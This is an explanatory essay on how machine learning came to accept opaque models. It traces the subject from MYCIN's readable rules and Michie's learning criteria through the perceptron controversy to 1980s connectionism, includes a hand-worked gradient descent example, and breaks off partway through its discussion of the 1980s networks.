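# How machine learning came to accept systems whose workings are not understood

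## What is not understood about a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable settings, called weights. A training program, not a person, sets the weights by running the function on examples and adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that makes the answers less wrong. Machine learning is the practice of having programs extract patterns from data, and deep learning is the branch that uses networks of many layers. Companies build, sell and rely on such networks, although the people who make them cannot explain in detail how the networks produce their outputs.

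Mechanistic ignorance means not knowing the internal steps by which a system turns its inputs into outputs. A model whose steps people cannot follow is called an opaque model, or black box. In the 1970s the builders of medical advice programs wrote rules that a doctor could read, whereas in 2026 safety reviewers judge systems that nobody can read in that way. Researchers dispute whether their field ever accepted this opacity or only tolerated it temporarily. Simon, Kunin and colleagues grant in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that deep learning is "famously a black-box learning method", but argue that a theory of it is on the way.

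### Training a network by hand

Take a network with one input, *x*, and two weights, *u* and *v*. It multiplies *x* by *u*, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and multiplies what remains by *v*:

output = *v* × max(0, *u* × *x*)

Large networks repeat this pattern across many units and layers. Without the cut-off at zero, or some other nonlinearity, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication.

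Suppose the right answer is always one and a half times the input, and the first training example pairs the input 2 with the answer 3. The weights start at arbitrary values, say *u* = 0.5 and *v* = 1, so the output is 1. A loss function measures the error. Here it is the square of the difference between the right answer and the output, (3 − 1)² = 4.

Gradient descent then asks of each weight how steeply the error would change if that weight alone went up. Calculus gives a slope of −8 for *u* and −4 for *v*; the minus signs mean that raising either weight lowers the error. The program moves each weight against its slope by a small fraction, the learning rate:

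new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

With a learning rate of 0.05, *u* rises to 0.9 and *v* to 1.2. The output becomes 2.16 and the error drops to about 0.71. A second step raises the weights to about 1.102 and 1.351, and the output to 2.98.

To find out whether the network has learned the rule or merely fitted one example, researchers test it on examples kept back during training, called a held-out test set. For the input 4, the network gives about 5.95, and the right answer is 6. According to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026), researchers normally accept a model that does well on the test set, and usually deploy it. If it does poorly, they change settings such as the learning rate or the network's layout and train again.

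Two oddities of this toy network also appear in full-scale networks. First, if the weights start out swapped, with *u* = 1 and *v* = 0.5, the same two steps end with the final weights swapped as well. The outputs are identical, so neither weight stands for "one and a half", or for anything else, on its own. Second, for the input −2 the network returns 0, where the rule gives −3. No test on positive numbers would catch this error, but it is obvious from the formula.

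A network with a billion weights does the same kind of arithmetic, and a computer carries it out exactly. A person doing one multiplication a second would need about 32 years to use each weight once. Simon and colleagues write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden", since researchers can record every weight, slope and intermediate value. They say the obstacle is complexity. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) similarly argues that the finished model is fully transparent as mathematics but has no intelligible interpretation in terms of the thing it models. At this scale, researchers have the formula but lack a plain description of what it does, such as "it returns zero for anything negative".

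### Three kinds of ignorance

Complaints that "nobody understands" neural networks run together at least three questions.

One thing that is not understood is how a particular trained model reaches its outputs, such as why a network labeled a certain scan as cancer. This is mechanistic ignorance in the strict sense, which Stein and Raidl call prediction opacity.

Researchers also do not understand why the training method works. The method is well known, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) finds nothing mysterious in how people carry it out. But gradient descent only reduces error step by step from wherever it starts, so it might easily get stuck, and a network with more weights than examples might simply memorise them. Classical learning theory gave guarantees for simpler models; according to Simon and colleagues, neural networks train and generalise better than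 that theory can guarantee or explain. The philosophers Stein and Raidl attribute the difficulty to training's dependence on the starting weights, on the particular training data, and on feedback, since each adjustment builds on the earlier ones. They suspect that some of the ignorance is permanent, because removing these features would change how networks learn.

Researchers also do not know how a model will behave in new conditions. They typically split one pool of examples at random into a training part and a test part, so a good test score is evidence only that the model will do well on similar examples. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives the example of a network that sorts medical images into cancer and non-cancer using non-medical information that happens to be in the picture. Such a network can have an excellent test score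 and still fail on images from elsewhere. Changes to a few pixels, too slight for a person to notice, can also make a network fail.

These kinds of ignorance can occur separately. For a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, mathematicians can prove that training reaches a unique solution, yet with enough inputs no one can hold the resulting model in mind. Someone who could read every line of a model of last year's shoppers would still not know what shoppers will want next year. It may also be possible to trust a model without reading it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises the philosopher Emily Sullivan's view that scientific understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, and not by opacity as such. If Sullivan is right, scientists could get a good part of what they want from evidence about the world, without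 knowing how the model works.

Much of the dispute over neural networks consists of people answering a different question from the one their critics asked. A test score helps show whether a network works on cases like those tested, but it doesn't explain what the network is doing.

### Transparency, explanation and opacity

Asking for an "interpretable" model can also mean two things. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which a person extracts from a trained model and which may not clarify how it works.

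Lipton, a machine learning researcher, further divided transparency into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation from the inputs and weights in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every part has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency means knowing how the training method behaves, for instance that it will settle on a unique answer. The two-weight network above is simulatable but hardly decomposable, since its weights mean nothing separately. A linear model with thousands of inputs, or with heavily processed ones, can be neither simulatable nor decomposable, so Lipton doubted the common belief that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not.

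Post-hoc explanations include maps of the pixels that most affected an output, lists of similar past cases, and sentences that a second model writes about the first. They don't require giving up accuracy, but they can mislead. Lipton warned that moving a single pixel may change the map considerably. A program tuned to produce satisfying explanations may also produce plausible false ones. People are in much the same position, since they may make decisions by one process and explain them by another.

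Philosophers had been working on a similar problem in computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. On his account, most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they run through too many steps too quickly.

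The stronger definition matters to this history because, if large networks are essentially opaque, researchers who wanted them could not have chosen a readable version instead. They could only use the networks or do without them. But Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, found a weakness in the definition's use of the word "relevant". A scientist can know all the steps of a simulation if it is divided into a few large stages. Nobody can know them all if the steps are single additions, but it is doubtful that each addition matters. Beisbart proposed instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

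That definition seems better for neural networks because it allows for partial success and does not count doing 32 years of multiplication as understanding. Ratti also resists the pessimism that Humphreys later extended to machine learning, because scientists keep meaningful control over other important parts of a machine learning system even when they cannot read what the network has learned.

### What acceptance would look like

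A researcher may want to understand a model but still publish it, sell it and move on without understanding it. What researchers privately want is therefore weak evidence of a norm, meaning a shared expectation about what counts as good work that reviewers, funders and employers enforce. Better evidence is what reviewers require, what organisations deploy and how researchers respond to critics of their field.

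Reviewers for NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, consider among other things whether a paper advances understanding "in a demonstrable way", whether people will use the results, and whether the paper handles a difficult task better than earlier work (NeurIPS, 2026). Papers built around a practical application should include an analysis of why their choices of method work or fail, and papers reporting a negative result need "deeper analysis" behind it. The general guidelines, which cover most submissions, require well-supported claims but do not require an analysis of why a successful method works.

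Published papers show a similar ranking. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, read 100 highly cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 and marked every quality that the papers presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of them, generalisation in 89% and novelty in 77%. The team chose such papers because authors write them to persuade reviewers, so they reveal what authors think reviewers want. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, used a coarser method on a larger sample, running word-based classifiers over 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Understanding was common enough to make their list of ten values, and interdisciplinary fields emphasised it more over time. Computer vision stressed performance, generalisability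 and novelty. These studies show that other qualities help a paper persuade reviewers more reliably than understanding does, but not that researchers scorn understanding.

Deployment is a harder test of the norm of accepting models whose workings are not understood, because holding back a model that scores well means giving up the benefits of using it. If a hospital shelved an accurate model because nobody understood how it worked, that would be good evidence against the norm.

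The field can respond to critics of opaque models by offering an explanation, offering a better test score, or telling them that they are asking for the wrong thing. Lipton made a serious case for the last reply. He argued that some objections to black boxes seem to rule out any model that could match or surpass human abilities on complex tasks, and that insisting on transparency to win doctors' trust might get in the way of better health care. This reply is strongest when the test closely resembles how the model will be used. But Lipton also observed that people ask for interpretability precisely when test performance does not reflect real-world consequences, and a better score does not answer the objection in those cases.

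People who release an opaque model may believe that understanding it is unnecessary and that a model should be judged by its predictions alone. The statistician Leo Breiman defended this view, known as instrumentalism, in 2001. Others may believe that understanding can come later. Simon and colleagues point out that steam engines came before thermodynamics, and that trial and error produced aeroplanes before aerodynamic theory improved them. Their own field has produced some early results, including a theory of how certain training settings should change with a network's width. Engineers can use this theory to tune a small model with little compute and carry the settings over to a large one.

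Researchers who expect a theory of deep learning face the objection that able people have looked for one for decades without success. They answer that deep learning's practical success is recent, that the field has grown, and that major sciences usually took decades too. This is reasonable, though steam and flight are cases where the theory did arrive, and they leave open whether one will come for deep learning before somebody badly needs it. People who expect a theory and people who think none is needed may release the same system. The difference shows later, in whether they keep funding the research and whether they ever delay a product for lack of a theory.

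### Four candidate explanations

One possible reason the field came to accept models it does not understand is that researchers can check a model's results without knowing how it works. They can compute the usual scores from just its predictions and the correct answers, whether or not they can interpret the model. If this was the main cause, acceptance should have come most easily where the test resembled the use, and met resistance where mistakes surface late or can kill people.

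A second possible explanation is that funders wanted measurable progress. An official who knows nothing of the methods can use scores to compare two teams, and DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, ran speech recognition contests on that basis. This explanation holds only if sponsors demanded scores before researchers came to want them too.

Alternatively, researchers may have accepted deep networks because they outperformed the methods that people could explain. In the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest, the only deep network entered had an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points below the runner-up. Dotan and Milli (2019) complicate this account in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, noting that one research team had already won four computer vision contests with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012, with far less effect.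 The ImageNet win also led researchers to judge progress more by results obtained with huge datasets and a great deal of computing power, the conditions that suit deep networks best. This account also needs evidence that people really could explain the methods that lost.

The remaining possible explanation is commercial competition, which rewarded speed. Birhane and colleagues found authors with corporate affiliations on 24% of the highly cited papers from 2008 and 2009, and on 55% of those from 2018 and 2019. These figures are consistent with the explanation but don't establish it, because companies may have made researchers more willing to accept opaque models or may have hired people who already accepted them. The best way to test the explanation is to compare dates. If researchers were already accepting opaque models before companies became heavily involved, competition may have sped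 up that acceptance but cannot have started it.

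## When learned rules had to be readable

In the 1970s and 1980s, people who built AI systems generally expected to be able to read them. This expectation came from expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as a list of if-then rules. It carried over to machine learning because many researchers wanted learning programs to write such lists for them.

### MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands

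In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a program to advise doctors on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. They wrote its rules from the judgment of specialists instead of having the program learn them, and gave each rule a number for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion.

During a consultation the program printed questions about the patient, and the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a session in which the doctor typed WHY when asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The program displayed the rule it was using. Earlier steps had established that the organism was gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the infection had not been caught in hospital, there was "strongly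 suggestive evidence", 0.8 on MYCIN's scale, that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. A second WHY displayed the rule that would use this finding to identify the organism. The doctor could type HOW to see how the program had reached an earlier finding. For the finding about oxygen, it cited another rule. For the staining result, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

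To make this possible, the program kept a tree of its goals and the rules it had tried for each one. WHY moved up the tree and HOW moved down. The programmers also built every rule from a library of 60 basic elements, each with a template for turning it into English, so they didn't have to write a separate description of each rule. The doctor saw a translation of the rule the program was actually using, so this was not a post-hoc explanation in Lipton's sense.

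The feature began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team's retrospective, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the team realised that an English version would partly justify the program's question to a doctor. A 1973 article by Anthony Gorry then gave the team a stronger reason. Gorry's group at MIT had a program that made good decisions about acute kidney failure, but Gorry thought that experts could improve such a program only if it explained its reasons in their terms, because otherwise they could not find and correct a mistaken step.

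The MYCIN team expected ordinary users to want explanations too, since doctors are morally and legally responsible for acting on a program's advice. Almost ten years later, the team surveyed 200 physicians, who ranked high-quality explanations first among the requirements for an acceptable system. The survey is good evidence of what doctors said they wanted, but weaker evidence that they would use such a system. MYCIN could explain its reasoning, but it never went into routine hospital use.

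### What a learned result had to look like

The hard part of building an expert system was getting the knowledge out of the experts. Michie's *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* reviewed a way around this, in which experts supply examples of their decisions and a program works out the rules. Michie defined an expert system as a source of "advice and explanation", and if the system had to explain its advice, people had to be able to understand those rules.

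Ryszard Michalski, one of the founders of the field, made this a principle. In *A theory and methodology of inductive learning*, Michalski (1983) described learning as a search through symbolic descriptions. His comprehensibility postulate required the result to resemble, in meaning and structure, a description that a human expert might produce from the same observations. Each component should be understandable as a single idea and translate directly into ordinary language. A formula that no expert could follow fails this standard, however well it predicts. Duch, Setiono and Zurada (2004) describe the original goal of machine learning in much the same terms.

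At the time, requiring readable rules did not seem to reduce accuracy much. In *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues (1986) tested a rule-learning program in three areas of medicine and found that its rules were about as accurate as human experts. The researchers could also cut the rule sets down drastically without making them less accurate. These results gave researchers in the field little reason to think they would have to choose between readable models and accurate ones.

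In 1988 Donald Michie separated three standards that a learning program might meet. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, give them as follows:

- **Weak:** the program's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- **Strong:** the program also provides what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as rules.
- **Ultra-strong:** the program also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than by studying the training data alone.

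Suppose a program learns to recognise crop diseases. It meets the weak criterion if it makes fewer mistakes after seeing 600 plants than after 300, and the strong criterion if it also prints its rules. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if farmers who read those rules become better at diagnosis than farmers who studied the same 600 plants instead.

The strong criterion is less demanding than Michalski's postulate, because a program can meet it by printing symbols that nobody can follow. Early programs for chess endgames produced decision trees, branching sequences of yes-or-no questions. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) recall in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that chess experts struggled to understand these trees because they were so complex. *Learning to Play* (2026) places most of modern machine learning below the strong criterion, at the weak level. This includes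 AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players of the board game Go.

### From readable rules to scores

The journal *Machine Learning* began publication in 1986, and its first editorial records what the field expected. In that editorial, *On Machine Learning*, Langley (1986) wrote that most papers should describe a running system that improved over time. A paper should also reveal principles of learning that went beyond its own program, so "yet another program" was not enough. Authors had to give enough detail for others to rebuild and test the system, but they did not need to print the code. "Judicious English paraphrases of rules and heuristics" would do, with an occasional commented trace of the system at work.

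In the advice about paraphrases, Langley assumed that a learning system would contain something that could be paraphrased, but the editorial did not explicitly require readable results or ask for scores against rival methods. Langley acknowledged the field's "bias towards symbolic representations rather than numeric ones" and added that this bias did not exclude numeric work. Readability in 1986 was more a shared assumption than a rule reviewers enforced, which may help explain why it faded with so little argument.

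In 1987 David Aha and other graduate students at the University of California, Irvine, where Langley worked, set up a public archive of datasets, now called the UCI repository. Researchers anywhere could use it to compare new and old methods on the same data. Michalski had used one of the datasets, on soybean diseases, to study how programs could learn readable diagnostic rules. Researchers could score a program's diagnoses with the dataset alone, but they had to ask plant pathologists whether they could follow the program's rules.

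The next year, at the European meeting where Michie presented the three criteria, Dennis Kibler and Langley argued that machine learning should become an experimental science. They wanted researchers to systematically vary the learning method or the features of the data and measure the effects. Langley also made this case to the journal's readers in *Machine learning as an experimental science*. Such experiments can help explain why a method works. A table showing that one program beat another on ten datasets is much easier to produce, but it usually can't explain why.

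Muggleton and colleagues attribute the decline of readability to the fact that accuracy was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not, which led definitions of machine learning in the 1990s to drop comprehensibility. They cite Tom Mitchell's definition, which Riddle (1998) used in teaching, under which a program learns from experience if its performance at some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with that experience. Yet Langley had described the field similarly in 1986, as the study of how intelligent systems "improve their performance over time". The wording had changed little, but the definition no longer assumed that the improving system would consist of symbols.

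In the late 1990s, Dietterich's *Machine Learning Research* surveyed four current directions in the field, and readability was not one of them. The first was to improve accuracy by combining many classifiers into an ensemble. Even if each classifier is a small decision tree that a person can read, the combined vote of a hundred trees is hard to follow. Researchers still worked on readable learning in specialities such as inductive logic programming, in which programs learn logical rules from examples.

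Langley came to regret how the experimental movement had turned out, and complained in *The changing science of machine learning* (2011) that comparing scores had displaced other aims. The complaint is more credible because Langley had helped start the movement. By then, though, comparing scores had also become the usual way to get a paper accepted.

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, also date the change from 1987, but they attribute it to the US government, whose contests rewarded predictive accuracy and not explainability. However, academics were building their own way to score methods at about the same time, with the Irvine archive, so funders were not simply imposing scores on unwilling researchers.

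### The trouble with readable systems

There were also good reasons to give up on hand-written rules. *Human and Machine Learning* (1986), another editorial in the new journal, noted that knowledge-intensive systems often took years to build. They were also brittle, because an unforeseen case might match no rule or the wrong one. Langley granted that such systems had succeeded in particular domains but said they had not led to great generality. People could not say what rules they used for tasks like recognising a face, so there was little to write down.

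Learned rules were expected to save labour, but some critics trusted them less than rules written by hand. In *Some comments on rule induction*, Bratko and Michie replied to one of these critics, Brian Bloomfield, and questioned whether writing rules by hand makes them more dependable.

Reading a rule also did not tell the user why it was right. One of MYCIN's rules recommended combining the antibiotic carbenicillin with a drug from another class, the aminoglycosides. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) pointed out that the rule did not mention the reason, which is that the two drugs reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. An expert would know this, but a novice could read the rule and still not understand the decision. William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, argued more generally in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) that the rules were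 condensed from underlying models of disease, and that nobody could justify them without going back to those models.

Clancey once labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". In a later memoir, Clancey called the label fatuous and suggested that "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate. MYCIN's users largely understood how the system worked, since they could trace every conclusion. But they might still lack the medical knowledge that connected the rules to the patient, and tracing would not supply it.

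A readable rule can also be false. An expert who reads it may notice the error, as happened in the 1990s with a learned rule about pneumonia patients. But people's sense of what is plausible is an uncertain guide. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) collected about 3,000 judgments of learned rules from online workers. The workers had no strong preference for simple rules, and in some domains they slightly preferred longer ones. These results are evidence against the common assumption that users will accept a model more readily if its rules are short.

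### Testing whether learned rules help people

Muggleton and colleagues tested Michie's ultra-strong criterion almost thirty years after he proposed it, in what they said was the first documented attempt. They based their measure on the reading comprehension tests that schoolchildren take. People study a program briefly and are then scored on how accurately they apply it to new cases.

In their first experiment, 78 cognitive science students answered questions about short programs that defined family relationships without naming them. Students who worked out what a program meant did better. For "ancestor", those who named the relationship correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7, while those who named it wrongly averaged 3.08. The researchers also shortened some programs by adding an intermediate concept, equivalent to "parent". This did not help in general, so a program's length was a poor guide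 to how well people would understand it.

The second experiment tested Michie's criterion. The team gave 43 students a list of reactions between imaginary chemicals and a few examples of pairs that did or did not count as "exothermic". The hidden rule was that two reactions in a row had to lead from the first chemical to the second, which is the same structure as the grandparent relationship. A learning program called Metagol could find this rule. Of the 22 students who first tried to find it themselves, one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new cases before reading Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterwards.

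Practice might account for some of that gain, but probably not for most of it. The remaining 21 students saw the rules without first trying to find them, and their average of 4.33 was not significantly different from 5.24. However, the conditions were favourable, because all the students had a background in logic and in Prolog, the programming language of the rules, and the whole solution took four lines. The experiment also weakens the argument that the field dropped comprehensibility because nobody could measure it. Researchers could have measured it in the 1990s too, but they would have needed a group of students each time, whereas a computer could score accuracy without any volunteers.

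Later trials were less encouraging. Ai and Muggleton's team first tried to teach people noughts and crosses with learned rules and found no consistent effect, perhaps because many adults already played well. They then disguised the game as a contest for islands and resources, and compared 29 online participants who saw explanations based on the learned rules with 29 who saw only examples and the right answers. The explanations helped people find wins that took two moves (p = 0.028), but people who received them got worse at finding wins that took three (p = 0.005). Ai and colleagues concluded that a learned rule helps only if it is short enough to absorb and easier to apply than working out the answer directly. The participants were a selected group with middling scores at the start, so the size of these effects may not carry over to other people.

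Some researchers still want machines to meet Michie's highest standard, ultra-strong learning. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls for making it a central objective for AI systems that do science. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do the teaching that this standard requires. They asked 144 people to choose the most informative check for finding a fault in a circuit. One group taught itself from examples with feedback, another also read explanations that language models had written from learned rules, and a third read short explanations by experts. The planned analysis found no significant difference between the groups. In an exploratory analysis, the experts' explanations helped people who had started out well, but the generated ones did not, even though language models acting as judges had rated the generated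 ones higher.

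## Early neural networks as theories of the mind

Many of the people who first built neural networks cared a great deal about how they worked, even though the networks contain no rules that a doctor or a programmer could read. Connectionism, the research programme that models thinking with networks of simple connected units, was partly an attempt to explain the brain, and a network that nobody understood was of little use as an explanation. Engineers who wanted the same networks to sort photographs had less reason to care how they worked.

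### Rosenblatt's perceptron

In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron at a press conference in Washington with the US Office of Naval Research, which funded the work. A perceptron has a grid of sensors, called a retina, and a layer of association units, each connected to some of the sensors. An output unit multiplies the signal from each association unit by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes only these weights. Rosenblatt proved that if any set of weights would give the correct output for every training example, the training procedure would find one in a finite number of steps.

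At the press conference a simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of its field, and got 97 of 100 trials right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected such a machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) reports that the perceptron judged two figures to be alike if they covered much the same part of the retina, whatever their shape. If the test had used triangles and squares of similar size, scattered over both sides, the perceptron could not have told the triangles from the squares.

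In a 1962 book, Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, listed fifteen unsolved problems and called two of them "the most baffling impediments" to further progress. One was separating a figure from its background, and the other was forming abstract concepts and recognising spatial relations. He also complained that more complicated perceptrons were hard to understand, because their equations were so general that their implications were obscure.

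### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent several years working out what perceptrons could not do. The usual example is exclusive-or, a task in which the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

Connect the two inputs directly to an output unit, with weights *a* and *b* and a threshold *t*. The simpler task "and", where both inputs must be 1, is easy: weights of 1 and 1 with a threshold of 1.5 will do it. Exclusive-or makes four demands on the weights:

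- inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so *t* cannot be negative
- inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so *a* > *t*
- inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so *b* > *t*
- inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so *a* + *b* ≤ *t*

The second and third demands together make *a* + *b* greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, which violates the fourth demand. No weights meet all four demands, so more training won't help.

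Adding one unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, solves the problem. The hidden unit receives each of the two inputs with a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both inputs are on. The output unit receives each input with a weight of 1 and the hidden unit with a weight of −2, and has a threshold of 0.5.

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output | Output |
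|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Researchers knew about this remedy at least eight years before Minsky and Papert's book came out. J. K. Hawkins described it in a 1961 review, and added that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate units.

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, went well beyond the exclusive-or example. Each of their association units could take input from several points of the retina, so a unit that received both inputs could have computed exclusive-or. They asked how many points a unit would need to take input from as the retina grew. To decide whether the number of active points is odd or even (parity), at least one unit needs input from the entire retina. To decide whether a figure is all in one piece (connectedness), the number of points also grows without limit. A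 perceptron therefore cannot do these tasks by adding up small pieces of local evidence, which is how it was supposed to reach decisions.

A simpler version of their proof about connectedness assumes that each association unit receives input from only a small circle. The proof uses a long figure that is in separate pieces. Changing either its left end or its right end joins the pieces, but changing both leaves the figure in pieces again. If the perceptron's total, after subtracting the threshold, is −1 for the original figure, the change on the left must add more than 1 for the perceptron to classify the result as connected. Only units near the left end can supply that increase. Likewise, the change on the right must add more than 1 through units near the right end. When both ends change, each group of units receives the same input as when only its own end changed, so both increases apply,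 the total exceeds +1, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

This argument holds for any weights, so nobody had to examine a trained perceptron to know that it would fail. The proof shows how much people can learn about a class of machines without studying any particular one.

Minsky and Papert wrote that most of the literature on perceptrons was "without scientific value". They objected that the field had not moved on to stricter standards, but in the same passage they said that its early romanticism had been right for its time, and that the solemn experts who complained of exaggerated claims had been more wrong than the enthusiasts. They chose the perceptron because it was the simplest parallel machine worth studying, and they hoped that understanding it would be the start of a general theory of computation.

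Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, conceded that there was "some hostility" in his work with Minsky on *Perceptrons*, and that part of the drive behind it came from seeing money and effort go into misleading practical applications. He insisted, though, that they had been asking what networks were good for, not whether they were good. The rest of the field wanted an answer to the second question.

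David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people are bad at parity and connectedness too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. Block wrote that Rosenblatt was trying to approximate human perception and would tend to think less of a machine that surpassed it. This is a fair answer if the perceptron is a theory of the mind, but it doesn't help someone who wants a machine to inspect photographs. Olazaran suspects some opportunism, because supporters could ignore the brain when a network worked and point out that brains fail too when it didn't.

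### How the dispute ended

Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved in early neural network research and found that the main projects were in trouble by the mid-1960s, several years before the publication of *Perceptrons*, the book often blamed for ending the research. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had tried repeatedly to train networks with more than one adjustable layer, but never found a general rule for doing it. The group moved to adaptive filters, in which a single trained unit removes interference from a signal. Engineers later built these filters into modems. A second group, at the Stanford Research Institute, got stuck on the same problem. Its members hired one of Minsky's students to teach them LISP and switched to building a robot.

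Rosenblatt kept working, with less and less money. Marvin Denicoff, then at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that the office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, whereas ARPA (later DARPA) could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. According to Denicoff, Rosenblatt never attracted that much money because the work was closer to traditional science and did not promise a large practical benefit. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

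At this stage, ARPA funded symbolic AI, whose programs people could read and which also seemed more likely to produce something useful. This suggests that funders' preference for useful results was not enough to make researchers accept opaque systems.

Olazaran's later article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), argues that the proofs did not show that neural networks had to be abandoned, and that people read them that way because symbolic AI had become established. The text of *Perceptrons* supports this. On networks with more layers, it offers only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and calls for research to confirm or reject that judgement. But Olazaran's thesis also makes a much stronger claim, that one side's technical superiority results from how a controversy ends and so cannot explain why it ended that way. Olazaran's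 own interviews count against this claim. Widrow said that the reason for giving up on neural networks was, if anything, the failure to train further layers. That failure had nothing to do with who was winning the argument.

Neither side in this dispute said that understanding was unnecessary. Block admitted that the more complex perceptrons were hard to analyse, but expected them to prove rich in possibilities once the mathematical tools became available. In 2026, Simon, Kunin and colleagues made much the same prediction about deep learning.

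### Engineers who wanted predictions

A different attitude was spreading among engineers who worked on pattern recognition, often with military money. In the early 1960s, for instance, engineers at the electronics company Philco were working for the US Army on automatically recognising features in photographs. According to *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)* (Jones, 2018), most pattern recognition researchers had stopped caring by the late 1960s whether neural networks resembled human thought, and used them to make predictions. One of these researchers, Laveen Kanal, wrote in 1968 that whatever success they had came from turning a problem about perception "into a classification problem".

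Breiman later defended this instrumentalism, and the engineers had decent grounds for it. A theory of how people see tanks does little to help an army find tanks in photographs. Some engineers who stopped trying to model the brain also still understood the systems they built. Widrow said of the adaptive antennas that "you can prove it mathematically", because a single unit without a threshold is simple enough to analyse completely.

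In 1955 Oliver Selfridge argued that a program that learned which features of its input were significant might make good decisions even if its programmer did not adequately understand those features. In *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, Mendon-Plasek (2023) finds that researchers in the early 1950s valued learning programs as a way to act when the relevant causes were ill-defined or unknown, and hoped that the programs would also produce new hypotheses.

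Mendon-Plasek reports, however, that before the 1980s pattern recognition researchers rarely justified learning programs by their percentage of correct answers, because they knew it was a poor way to compare systems that had learned from different data in different ways. So some researchers were willing to use decisions they didn't understand long before there was a standard score for judging them. At least for this group, that weakens the idea that acceptance came after systems were easy to check.

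### Looking inside the networks of the 1980s

Connectionism revived in the 1980s, when researchers found a practical way to train hidden units. Paul Smolensky, one of its leading theorists, wrote in 1988 that it had grown in about five years from "an obscure cult" into a vigorous movement. Its goal was to explain the mind, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes advocates who aimed to replace formal rules and sentence-like representations in psychological theories.

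The training method was backpropagation, which extends the gradient descent described earlier to networks with many hidden units. It replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. The method works backwards from the output error to calculate how much each hidden unit contributed to it.

Papert was not impressed that one of the new networks had learned exclusive-or, because it had needed 2,232 repetitions of a training cycle. It bothered him more that a person could train the network simply by supplying inputs and corrections, without considering what went on inside, as a strict behaviourist would train an animal. He called connectionism "behaviorism in computer's clothing". The phrase accurately describes the training procedure, but in the best-known papers of the period, connectionists did not ignore what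 their networks had learned.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams introduced backpropagation to a wide audience in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), and one of their main examples was a network whose hidden units they could interpret. It learned facts about two invented families, one English and one Italian, which had twelve people each and family trees of the same shape. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", it had to name every relative who fitted. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input did not indicate anyone's nationality, age or side of the family. The network had to encode each person in six hidden units.

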